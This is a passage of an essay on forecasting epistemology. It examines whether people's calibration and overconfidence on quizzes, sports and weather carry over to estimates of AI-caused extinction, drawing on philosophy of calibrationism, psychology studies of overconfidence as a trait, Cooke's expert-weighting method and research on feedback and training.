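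Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected that every belief comes from many types of process at once. Someone who looks out of a window and concludes that there is a maple outside is using her eyesight, looking through glass and identifying a tree by its leaves. These processes aren't equally reliable, so reliabilists can't decide whether her belief is justified until they choose one. Conee and Feldman argued that nobody had found a satisfactory way to choose.

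A reliabilist might answer that people usually know which process matters. Most of us would judge the person at the window by how well she identifies trees. This answer helps less with Alice's estimate, because she and Bob would disagree about which process produced it. Bob might call it "confident prediction about new technology", which has a poor record, while Alice might call it "careful reasoning about what a capable agent would do", which has almost no record.

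### Correcting your own credence

Even if we knew which record was relevant, it isn't obvious that a forecaster should change her credence to match it. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own opinions like instrument readings. If a thermometer is right half the time and reads 53 degrees, and we have nothing else to go on, we should be 50% confident that it is 53 degrees. Perhaps a forecaster should treat her conclusion about AI the same way.

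Roush (2009) defends a rule of this kind in *Second Guessing*. Her example is an eyewitness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer and then learns from psychologists that confident eyewitnesses are overconfident. The argument that the eyewitness should revise her confidence has four steps.

1. She believes that her credence in the claim is 95%.
2. She believes that when she has a credence of 95% in such a claim, its objective probability is some other number, say 70%.
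3. Together, these imply that the objective probability that John is the murderer is 70%.
4. By what philosophers call the Principal Principle, people should match their credence in a claim to what they think its objective probability is. She should therefore be 70% sure.

The correction can also raise her probability, if she learns that people like her are underconfident. The formula that turned Ines's 90% into 75% uses the same reasoning, but Roush's version is a rule for forecasters to apply to themselves.

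Alice could accept the rule but object to the second step, because she doesn't know how often claims like hers come true. If she has no belief about her reliability, Roush's rule gives her no reason to change anything. But Roush lets people estimate their reliability from anything relevant they know about how they think, including findings about other people, so Bob could argue that the studies of overconfidence apply. Roush recommends that people who rely on a track record use the most specific class that they have reason to think is relevant and for which they have data. In Mira's case, "technology" and "disasters" both qualify once we set aside the class with only four forecasts, but they suggest opposite corrections.

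Roush also explains why Alice couldn't keep correcting herself indefinitely. Suppose she moves from 90% to 75%. To correct the 75%, she would need to know what happened in other cases where she moved from 90% to 75%, not in cases where she started at 75%. Roush suspects people usually run out of such evidence very early, perhaps after one correction.

A different objection concerns calibrationism, the view that someone's credence should equal her expected reliability. In *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, Isaacs (2021) argues that this view relies on the base-rate fallacy, which is judging how likely something is from a test's accuracy while ignoring how common the thing is.

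For example, suppose Alice judges that AI will cause extinction, and she would reach the right answer 75% of the time whether or not it was going to. A calibrationist might say that her credence should be 75%. But the right credence also depends on how likely extinction was before we heard her opinion:

new odds of extinction = old odds × (0.75 / 0.25)

The result is about 0.03% if we start from Freitas-Groff's lowest figure, 1 in 10,000, and 37.5% if we start from his highest, 1 in 6. Even if we know how reliable Alice is, we still have to choose a reference class for extinction.

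Roush could reply that her rule already takes the base rate into account, because it uses how likely this claim is to be true given that Alice holds it with this confidence, rather than how often she is right in general. If we knew that 3% of the catastrophes she confidently predicted had happened, that figure would already reflect how rare catastrophes are. This reply seems right, and it limits the base-rate objection to cruder versions of calibrationism. But Bob can use only the cruder versions, because all he has is an average error from quizzes and elections, where the answers people favour are right much more often.

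Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, raises a problem that would remain even if we knew Alice's reliability exactly. In the main example, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that she may be short of oxygen, and that people at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. It seems that she should now be only 50% confident in her conclusion. This reasoning depends on two premises, which Schoenfield calls Bridge and Independence.

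- *Bridge:* her credence should equal her expected reliability.
- *Independence:* she must estimate her reliability without relying on the reasoning that is in doubt.

Without Independence, the pilot could check her sums, see that they show enough fuel, and conclude that she must have got it right this time. If Alice accepts Independence, she can't dismiss the evidence of overconfidence by pointing to how convincing her stories about AI are.

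But Independence may be hard to apply to a belief like Alice's. Schoenfield discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's suggestion that when someone has to set aside a very large part of what she believes, there may be no answer to how reliable she is. Alice's view of extinction depends on what she thinks about intelligence, economics, politics and human nature. If she sets all of that aside, she may not have enough left to judge whether the quiz results apply to her.

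The dilemma is over which claim should receive the credence. If people give it to whatever they concluded, then anyone with a good record would be rational in believing her conclusion, however badly she reasoned. Schoenfield imagines someone who is usually good at simple reasoning about coins, sees a coin land heads a hundred times, and decides that tails must be next. Her good record would make her confidence in tails rational. The forecaster who announces an alien landing would also be rational in her confidence if her record on elections counted.

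The other option is for people to give the credence to whatever their evidence supports, even if they concluded something else. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz defend a principle of this kind, called Evidential Calibration, in *Respecting All The Evidence*. Schoenfield thinks it leads to strange results. Suppose a mother is 80% confident that her child will win a dance competition, and learns that her confidence in her children is always 20 points too high. She can infer that her evidence supports 60%. But if she then subtracts 20 points from that, she ends up at 40%, which is absurd.

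The comparison with thermometers also fails under this option, because we base our confidence on the thermometer's reading, not on the actual temperature. White asks why the evidence shouldn't fully determine our credence if it can determine which claim to believe.

Schoenfield suggests avoiding the problem by treating calibrationism as advice about how to reason, not as an account of what the evidence supports. The pilot who can't trust her own arithmetic should adjust her confidence in her conclusion to match her reliability, but someone on the ground with a clear head should just check the fuel. Applied to extinction, this would give Alice a reason to moderate her estimate if she can't tell whether her reasoning is sound, but it would give Bob much less reason to reject the estimate without examining her arguments.

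Philosophers still disagree about this. Ye (2023), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, describes problems with the traditional view but still defends the idea that credences should match reliability. In a later paper, *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield argues that if we treat our reasoning like any other instrument, we can't coherently allow for uncertainty about what rationality requires.

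Equally good records for Alice and Bob wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose they confidently predict opposite outcomes, and each is right more than half the time when this confident. Following Roush's rule for both would mean giving more than 50% to extinction and more than 50% to survival, which is impossible. Roush concludes that the rule gives no answer here without further information, such as a reason to think that one of them has made a mistake. It doesn't follow that they should adopt the midpoint of their probabilities.

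### If nothing carries over

*In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. Alexander argues that a number is a convenient way to say how likely something seems, and that it doesn't have to show how much the person giving it knows. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that such probabilities are legitimate in principle, but they argue that existing estimates of AI-caused extinction are too unreliable to justify government policy.

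Other defenders reply that people who avoid numbers still make estimates. Calling a risk "negligible" is an estimate, and readers may interpret the word very differently. Numbers also make it easier to see how people respond to news. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and a 70% chance on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened. These are good reasons to state a credence in extinction as a number, but not to trust that number, because the Ukraine forecast, unlike one of extinction, had a precedent in Russia's 2014 invasion and was soon tested.

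A stronger objection, from the Cosmos Institute, is that no outcome could show a 30% credence in extinction to be wrong. This is true of any single credence, including the superforecaster's in a ceasefire. People can check hers only alongside similar forecasts, so this objection depends on the one about reference classes.

Anyone who accepts the full argument that calibration doesn't carry over to extinction forecasts must also give up Bob's criticism of Alice, which relies on general human overconfidence. If the lack of similar cases means that a superforecaster's success with elections is no evidence for their extinction estimate, then overconfidence in quizzes is no evidence against Alice's. The studies of overconfidence would then give no reason to lower an estimate of 90% or raise one of 0.01%.

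Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction are too high, but mostly for reasons specific to AI, such as who chooses to work in the field. They accept that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive and set them aside, because high estimates are being used to argue for restrictions on people's freedom, and they think those who want restrictions should have to justify their numbers. That principle is about who must persuade whom in a democracy, and a reasonable person could accept it and still think the risk is high. A reader commenting on their essay objects that the uncertainty also applies to their own claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can justify their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

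They can still argue for that view from their beliefs about AI. Alice can dispute those beliefs on their merits without appealing to anyone's calibration on other questions.

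## Whether a person's miscalibration carries over from one task to another

Nobody can test directly whether skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction, but psychologists have often tested whether overconfidence carries over between unrelated tasks with known answers. They give the same people two or more such tasks, measure each person's overconfidence on each, and check whether the most overconfident people on one are also the most overconfident on another.

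They report the result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that a person's error on one task exactly predicts their error on the other, and 0 means that it doesn't help to predict it. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation between people on one task that their results on the other can account for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%.

Correlations compare people with one another, so they can help show whether Alice in particular is likely to be overconfident about AI, given that she was overconfident about something else. Bob's broader claim about people in general depends on average errors, which correlations don't measure.

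### Baseball, puzzles and body weights

In the summer of 2023, psychologists tested whether overconfidence is a personality trait by giving three tasks to 381 American baseball fans. The fans predicted the winners of ten upcoming games, solved ten difficult visual puzzles, and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs, where a guess within 10 pounds counted as correct. After each task, they estimated their own score, the average score, and the percentage of participants who got each score from 0 to 10. The researchers used these answers to measure three kinds of overconfidence.

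- *Overestimation* is the score someone thinks she got minus the score she actually got.
- *Overplacement* is how far she thinks she beat the average participant minus how far she actually did.
- *Overprecision*, in this study, is the spread of the real scores minus the spread that she predicted.

Ten months later, 138 of the fans came back for a similar session with a fourth task. In a separate experiment, 135 American football fans predicted ten games in each of two consecutive weeks.

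| Form of overconfidence | Between tasks, 2023 | Between tasks, ten months later | Football predictions, one week apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Overplacement | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overprecision | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Going by the first two rows, we could probably learn little about Alice's views on AI from her quiz results. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for between 1% and 2% of the differences between people. It is also an average, and for the puzzles and the weights the correlation in overestimation was −0.01. Even on the same task a week later, the correlations for overestimation and overplacement were below 0.3, whereas scores on standard personality scales taken a week apart correlate at about 0.9.

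Older experiments found somewhat stronger links between a person's miscalibration on different tasks. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) found correlations of around 0.5 using tests of knowledge on subjects such as life expectancy in different countries. In *The Domain Specificity and Generality of Overconfidence* (West and Stanovich, 1997), 123 students took a knowledge test and tried to slide pennies into a target zone, predicting their performance before each block of trials. The correlations were between 0.07 and 0.24.

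Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, compared students' overconfidence about general knowledge with their overconfidence about eyewitness memory. Two people spoke to a psychology class for about 25 minutes, and two to seven days later the students answered 46 questions about what they had seen, such as the colour of a speaker's shirt. They also answered 46 general-knowledge questions, such as which animal ambergris comes from. Among 117 students, the correlation between overconfidence on the two sets of questions was 0.34. It was 0.17 in a second experiment, in which 96 students watched a film clip instead of live speakers.

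Miscalibration seems to carry over less as the tasks become less alike. It correlates more strongly between two tests of knowledge than between a quiz and a game with pennies. The experiments used different measures, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person's miscalibration on a quiz may be a poor guide to their miscalibration on a question as different as extinction.

Bornstein and Zickafoose also looked separately at the two components of overconfidence, and found that confidence carried over from one set of questions to the other more than accuracy did. The students' average confidence on one set correlated with their average confidence on the other at 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second. For the share of answers they got right, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.16.

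So what carries over is mostly a person's level of confidence, and the same level can be too high on one task and too low on another. Suppose Karl is 80% sure of every answer he gives. He is overconfident by 20 points on a quiz where he gets 60% right, and underconfident by 10 points on one where he gets 90% right. If Alice is confident about most things, we might suspect that a more timid person with the same evidence would have given a less extreme probability of extinction, but we wouldn't know which of them was closer to what the evidence supports.

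Discrimination, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, carries over even less reliably. In *Does domain matter?*, Dentakos, Saoud and colleagues (2019) tested people on general knowledge, financial calculations, probability calculations and recognising emotions. People who resisted overconfidence on one task tended to resist it on the others, but people who discriminated well on one task did not reliably do so on the others. Bornstein and Zickafoose did find correlations for discrimination, but they were weak, at 0.16 and 0.24. This affects whether rankings of forecasters carry over, because a forecaster can have an excellent Brier score mainly through discrimination, as Tom did.

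### Why 0.68 is weaker evidence than it looks

The baseball study's high correlation for overprecision, the form of overconfidence that Bob needs, looks like an exception. But the figure depends heavily on how the researchers calculated each person's score:

overprecision = variance of the real scores − variance of the scores she predicted

The real scores on the baseball task had a variance (a measure of spread) of about 2.4, which was the same for every participant. Each participant's score was this number minus the variance they predicted, so someone who predicted 5 scored −2.6 and someone who predicted 2 scored 0.4. Subtracting people's answers from a constant doesn't change how strongly those answers correlate, so 0.68 is just the correlation between the spreads that people reported on different tasks, and it doesn't depend on whether a particular person was right.

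Participants reported these spreads three times in a session of about 20 minutes, each time by moving 11 sliders, one for each possible score. Anyone who set the sliders to similar heights each time would have looked consistently unsure, even if they were only in a hurry. Participants were also estimating other people's scores, which differs from judging how sure they were of their own answers.

The study found stable differences between people, but the average participant was too uncertain rather than overprecise on all three tasks. On the baseball task, people predicted a variance of 5.58 on average, more than twice the real one.

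The same researchers then tested whether the consistency would survive a change of format. They showed 242 people ten blurred images and asked them to choose between two labels for each, then to estimate how many they had got right. The participants expressed how certain they were of this estimate in four ways:

- on a scale from 1 to 7
- by betting up to a dollar that the estimate was within one point of their real score
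- by giving a range they were 90% sure contained the score
- by assigning a probability to every possible score

If everyone had a definite degree of certainty in mind, these four answers should have agreed fairly well, but the average correlation between them was 0.11. To see how much of the disagreement came from careless answering, the researchers simulated people who held coherent beliefs but reported them with as much random error as the real participants. The average correlation in the simulation was 0.46. Academics at a conference had also predicted higher correlations than those observed.

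Participants may not have cared much about blurred images, so the researchers repeated the test with 163 basketball fans, who were asked to predict the winner and margin of the first game of the 2023 NBA Finals on the day it was played. The average correlation between the same four measures rose to 0.20, which is still low. The width of the range people gave was almost unrelated to how much they bet or to the spread of the probabilities they assigned.

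The format of a question can also change how overconfident people are. In ten experiments on sports results and other people's preferences, Hu and Simmons (2023) found, contrary to their expectation, that asking people to spread probability over all the possible outcomes usually made them more overconfident. They attribute this to the exercise reinforcing what people already believe.

The baseball researchers concluded that most people have only a vague sense of how sure they are, and construct an answer to each question from it. If so, the amount by which a person is miscalibrated may change with the type of question, even when the subject stays the same. A correction calculated from Alice's 90% ranges might not suit the percentages she gives for the same events.

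### Is overconfidence a trait?

Other psychologists think the evidence for a general trait is strong. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, accept that correlations between single measures tend to be modest. But they use the statistical methods of personality research and find that overestimation, overplacement and overprecision share a component, which they call core overconfidence. It is stable over short and long periods, and it correlates with narcissism and with actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own views.

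Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, think earlier researchers had trouble finding a trait of overconfidence because people's overconfidence scores on most tasks also depend on how good they are at the task. They invented the blurred-image task to avoid this. Each image appears for a fraction of a second, and the viewer has to say, for example, whether it showed a chimpanzee or a baseball player. In their first two studies, the correlations between people's estimated and actual scores were −0.17 and −0.02, so people had no real idea how they had done. Those who said they had done well must have based their confidence on something other than their performance. People's estimates of their scores were also more stable on a retest than overconfidence on tests of reasoning and numeracy.

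The two sides then agreed on what would count as evidence and ran an experiment together. They gave 942 American adults new tasks where success was meant to be a matter of chance. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* reports robust links between participants' confidence on one task and on another, and concludes that overconfidence might be a trait. The sceptics have since said that measuring confidence in only one way was a weakness of the experiment.

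The design also limits what we can learn about Alice. When success is random, differences in overconfidence are mostly differences in confidence, which both sides already agreed were fairly stable. The experiment shows that some people feel sure without any reason to, but not whether they are also too sure about subjects they have studied for years.

There is also some evidence against a shared core of overconfidence. *Overconfidence is universal?* compared overplacement with overprecision among 319 people from four populations. People who placed themselves too high were only slightly more overprecise than others (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.15), and the link disappeared on a second measure of overplacement.

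Much of the disagreement comes from asking different statistical questions. The sceptics look at how well one measure predicts another. Personality researchers combine many measures, so that the peculiarities of each task cancel out and whatever the tasks share is left. Both can be right about the same data. Suppose any two tasks correlate at r, and someone averages a person's overconfidence over k tasks to predict it on one new task. The correlation between the average and the new task is:

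r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

As k grows, this approaches the square root of r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between two tasks | Average of ten tasks with average of ten others | Average of ten tasks with one new task | Highest possible with one new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The first row uses the baseball study's average for overestimation. Averages over ten tasks would correlate at 0.58, which looks like a real if imperfect trait. But even a perfect measure of that trait would account for only 12% of the differences between people on a single new task.

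The correlation of 0.12 may be too low because the tasks were so short. The baseball fans picked winners no better than chance, so much of the variation in their results was luck, and longer tasks would probably have produced higher correlations. That is a good reason to think the trait exists, but it doesn't make the trait more useful for correcting Alice, because she is giving one probability for one event and luck can't cancel out as it could over a long series. The table also assumes that the new task resembles the old ones as much as they resemble each other, and forecasting extinction probably resembles them less.

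If any trait helps calibration, it may be actively open-minded thinking, although this trait doesn't simply make people less sure. In the baseball study, people higher in the trait predicted narrower spreads of scores, which made them better calibrated because most spreads were too wide. In the two later experiments on formats, they gave wider 90% ranges. They might be adjusting their certainty up or down as the task requires, but the researchers found few consistent links between the trait and their measures, so I would not rely on that interpretation.

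### The average error changes with the task

Bob's argument depends more on whether people are overconfident on average than on which people are. In the baseball study, people were overconfident on average on some tasks but not on others. The last row comes from the 242 people who looked at blurred images.

| Task | Average score out of 10 | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting baseball games | 5.02 | 5.49 | +0.47 |
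| Visual puzzles | 4.38 | 4.21 | −0.18 |
| Guessing weights | 1.85 | 5.40 | +3.56 |
| Blurred images | 6.53 | 4.39 | −2.14 |

The estimates all lie between about 4 and 5.5, while the real scores range from under 2 to over 6. People seem to have guessed a middling score on every task, so whether they overestimated or underestimated themselves depended mainly on how hard the task was. Guessing weights was much harder than it looked. On the blurred images, people thought they had done worse than chance.

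This looks like the hard-easy effect again. Moore and Healy found that people's errors in comparing themselves with others go the opposite way. People wrongly think they did worse than others on difficult tasks and better on easy ones. About 64% of the overconfidence studies they counted examined overestimation. Bob therefore can't use most of that literature to show that people are too sure of their answers, because overestimation is a different error, and its direction changes easily.

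Calibration can depend on the kind of task as well as its difficulty. *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments* (Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2002) reports that people are generally overconfident about their accuracy on tests of thinking and knowledge, but underconfident about their judgements of what they see.

Bornstein and Zickafoose's students are the best case for Bob here. In the first experiment, they were overconfident by 16 points about general knowledge, where they got 31% of the questions right, and by 19 points about what they had witnessed, where they got 55% right. In the second experiment, the figures were about 11 and 10 points. The direction and rough size of the error carried over, despite the large difference in difficulty in the first experiment. But both questionnaires asked people to search their memories and choose one of four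 answers, so the subject changed but the kind of task didn't. The results therefore support carry-over between quizzes much more than carry-over from quizzes to a forecast that someone builds up from arguments about AI.

### Past facts and future events

A quiz question already has an answer, while the question of whether AI will cause extinction is about the future. This difference could matter because people give more extreme probabilities for things they see as knowable in principle than for things they see as a matter of chance.

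Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, had the same people answer general-knowledge questions and give probabilities for the results of basketball games. They chose the right answer more often on the general-knowledge questions, and their probabilities were more accurate overall, but they were also more overconfident and worse calibrated than on basketball. Someone who measured their overconfidence with a general-knowledge quiz and used the result to correct their basketball forecasts would have corrected them too much.

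Ronis and Yates found that people who were confident about general knowledge were usually confident about basketball too, but the other parts of good judgement were only weakly consistent across the two subjects. They also tried three ways of asking for probabilities. One of them gave people an irrelevant cue, which increased both their confidence and their overconfidence.

*Subjective confidence in forecasts* (1982) cites a robust finding from earlier research that people without special training generally know more when they are more confident. A decision-maker can therefore learn something from a forecaster being more confident about one event than another, even if the percentages are wrong. With extinction, there is usually only one forecast, so the decision-maker can't make this comparison.

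Friedman's security officials had similar biases about present facts and future events, so timing may not explain the difference that Ronis and Yates found. Their questions differed in subject as well as timing, and people may have been less overconfident about basketball mainly because they knew that the better team can lose, not because the games were in the future. If so, the errors in extinction forecasts may depend on how a person thinks about the question. Someone who thinks that facts about AI already settle the outcome would tend to give a more extreme probability than someone who sees it as a matter of luck, even if both had read the same arguments.

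### Weighting experts by test questions

Some analysts routinely rely on a person's calibration carrying over from one task to another. Governments and companies sometimes need probabilities for things that nobody can measure yet, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level or how likely a volcano is to erupt. The analysts ask several experts and then decide how much weight to give each one's answer. In the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991, they base the weights on how the experts answer test questions whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the steps.

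1. For each test question, every expert usually gives three numbers: one she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one it has a 95% chance of falling below.
2. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If she is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into them.
3. The analyst calculates how far the real shares differ from these, and then how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least as badly by luck. That probability is her calibration score.
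4. The analyst also gives her an information score, which is higher if her ranges are narrow.
5. Her weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined answer performs best on the test questions.

The formula behind the third step, for N test questions, is:

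T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × log(s / p)

Here s is the share of true values that fell into a bin and p is the share that should have. The analyst gets the score by comparing T with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows results for 20 questions, assuming that an expert's misses are split evenly between too high and too low and that the other true values are split evenly above and below her middle number.

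| True values outside her 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.24 |
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.006 |

If their ranges are equally informative, an expert who misses four times gets about 100 times as much weight as one who misses eight times. The method therefore relies heavily on the assumption that these differences will hold on the questions that matter.

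In 2017, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke examined 33 professional studies to test whether weighting experts by their performance on test questions improves the combined answer on other questions. They usually couldn't check the answers to the questions each study was meant to resolve, because nobody knew the true answers. So they used cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the test questions and scoring the combined answer on the rest. When they used 80% of the test questions to set the weights, the weighted combination scored better than a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand.

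The weighted combination outscored the simple average because it gave narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, it was somewhat worse calibrated but much more informative, and the overall score multiplies calibration by informativeness. This is evidence that something about an expert's performance carries over to new questions, but not that weighting experts by their calibration makes the combined answer better calibrated.

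Calleo reports that Robert Clemen and other critics object to the scoring itself because the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, so an expert can sometimes improve it by giving answers she doesn't believe. For example, someone who knew nothing could give very wide ranges for 18 of 20 questions and impossible ranges for the other two, one too high and one too low. If she also set her middle numbers too high for half the questions and too low for the rest, she would get a perfect calibration score, and only her low information score would count against her. The critics also found that the weights are sensitive to which test questions the analyst chooses.

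Calleo adds that the calculation assumes the test questions are independent, when their answers often share a cause, such as when an analyst asks about the same economic indicator in several countries. One surprise can then make a well-calibrated expert miss many questions at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them.

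Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones in three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth. If the 20 questions in the table carried as much information as 12 independent ones, the expert who missed four would get about 13 times, not 100 times, as much weight as the one who missed eight. The experts' ranking would stay the same, but the analyst would have much less reason to ignore the worse one. Calleo warns that conclusions about individual experts depend on how one models the links between questions.

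Cooke's method doesn't require calibration to carry over from one subject to another. To keep the test questions relevant, analysts usually take them from the experts' own field, often from the same set of measurements as the unknown quantity. General-knowledge questions would be easier to write but would probably work worse. Judging by the students and sports fans, a quiz about capital cities would mainly show which volcanologists tend to be confident.

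The same reasoning makes the method hard to use for extinction. Bob could give Alice 20 questions about next year's progress in AI, and the organisers of a 2022 tournament on existential risk asked forecasters short-range questions alongside the long-range ones. If Alice does well, we should trust her more about next year's AI. To find out whether we should also trust her more about extinction, an analyst would have to hold back some extinction questions and score her on those, but no extinction questions have known answers.

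## Feedback and training

Bob has another argument, which doesn't rely on quiz results. He says people become well calibrated by finding out, quickly and often, whether their forecasts were right. But no forecaster has seen a human extinction, and most forecasts of AI-caused extinction won't be resolved for decades. He concludes that nobody has had the chance to become well calibrated about AI-caused extinction, so the probabilities people give are probably very inaccurate.

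Alice can't deny that the feedback is missing, but she can ask whether calibration depends on it so heavily, and whether people could learn calibration on other questions and apply it to AI-caused extinction.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had opposite attitudes to experts, tried to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of judgement, and Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions under time pressure. To their surprise, they agreed on two conditions, which they set out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

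- *A regular environment.* Some cues must reliably go with what happens next. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses. But no public information is likely to show which shares will rise, because their prices would already reflect it.
- *A chance to learn the cues.* The expert needs long practice with fast, clear feedback. Experienced nurses could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, because they had seen many sick infants.

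Nobody who forecasts extinction meets the condition about learning. Each year of survival provides only very weak feedback. If one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, ten years of survival would raise the odds in favour of the lower figure by less than 10%. Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters on how well they predict another skilled group's median forecast. This gives them feedback sooner, but not about whether extinction will happen.

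Alice does get feedback on smaller questions, such as how capable next year's AI systems turn out to be, but this could make her too confident about extinction. Kahneman and Klein warn that financial and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-range judgements, can become overconfident from their success and trust their long-range judgements too much, even though feedback on those is slow, sparse and ambiguous.

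It's harder to say whether the environment is regular enough. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting has almost no usable cues. Their example is that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao could have been female. The twentieth century would then have been very different, but nobody can say how. The future of AI may depend on similar accidents. Alice could answer that she is predicting only an ending that nearly every course of events leads to. She and Bob disagree mostly about whether that's true, so we can't judge whether the environment is regular enough without taking a side on AI.

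Both conditions also concern intuitions, which come to mind without explicit reasoning. Astronomers who estimate the risk from large asteroids have had no feedback on it either, but they rely on a theory instead. Alice has arguments too, and a lack of feedback doesn't show they are wrong. But she probably relies on intuition when she turns those arguments into a number.

Skill also differs from calibration, since people who can't predict an event can still be well calibrated if they admit how little they know. Kahneman and Klein doubt that people usually do this, because confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, not on how good it is. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about each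 new candidate.

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They got 53% right, hardly better than guessing, but their average confidence was 68%. The lowest confidence on a two-choice scale is 50%, so people who are guessing can err only toward overconfidence. These people could still have avoided that error by answering 50%, but they mostly gave higher numbers.

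### Rain, tornadoes and diagnoses

Weather forecasters are the usual example of how feedback can improve calibration. In a later version of their review, Lichtenstein and colleagues called them "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically had several years' experience of giving probabilities. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, also concluded that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. But the Salt Lake City forecasters of 1951 gave probabilities of rain that were too high even though they could check their forecasts just as quickly, so feedback may not remove an error that a forecaster has a reason to keep making.

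Tornadoes give forecasters fewer chances to learn. Vescio and Thompson, in *Subjective Tornado Probability Forecasts in Severe Weather Watches*, tested their own forecasts at the US Storm Prediction Center in 1997 and 1998. Before the center issued each of 166 severe-weather watches, they wrote down the probability of at least one tornado in the area. When they said 50%, a tornado occurred 47% of the time. Their penalty for miscalibration was 0.004, compared with 0.015 for the imaginary Ines.

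The same two people, looking at the same weather, were much less accurate about how strong the tornadoes would be. Of the watches for which they had predicted a strong tornado, 31 had tornadoes, but only 8 had a strong one. Vescio and Thompson blame a poor understanding of what happens inside individual storms. The feedback was also worse, because the scale for tornado strength measures damage, and a tornado that damages nothing gets the lowest rating.

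We can infer little about extinction from this good result, because tornadoes weren't rare in these forecasts. At least one occurred in 63 of the 166 watches (38%), so the forecasters had a useful frequency to start from.

When an event is rare, a forecaster can have an excellent record without any skill. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 regions of the United States, and claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% of them were right. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, reports a critic's reply that anyone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Similarly, someone who has dismissed every prediction of human extinction has a perfect record, but that record isn't evidence of skill.

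Doctors seem to be less well calibrated than weather forecasters. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, cite research that found clinicians overconfident in their diagnoses and cancer specialists overconfident about clinical trials. They contrast these groups with weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who all get timely feedback and are very well calibrated.

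A doctor's feedback can even be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and made his predictions come true.

These comparisons fit Bob's argument, but they don't prove it. Doctors and weather forecasters differ in other ways, including how often they have to state a probability and what happens if they miss something dangerous. Experiments on training are better evidence, because the researchers decide who gets feedback.

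### What people learn from training

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 training sessions, each with 200 probability judgements followed by detailed feedback. Participants improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with three sessions, produced the same pattern.

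People who improve that quickly may just be learning to be less sure. Bornstein and Zickafoose tested something close to this in their film-clip experiment. Two days after the students answered the general-knowledge questions, and just before they answered questions about the film, the researchers gave them one of three messages.

| What the students read | Average confidence about the film | Overconfidence |
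|---|---|---|
| Nothing about overconfidence | 69% | 17 points |
| Most people are overconfident | 58% | 10 points |
| They themselves had been overconfident | 54% | 2 points |

So just reading Bob's premise seems to have made students less confident, and less overconfident, about a different subject. In Gigerenzer's experiment in Konstanz, a similar warning had made no difference. But neither message measurably improved the students' calibration scores or discrimination.

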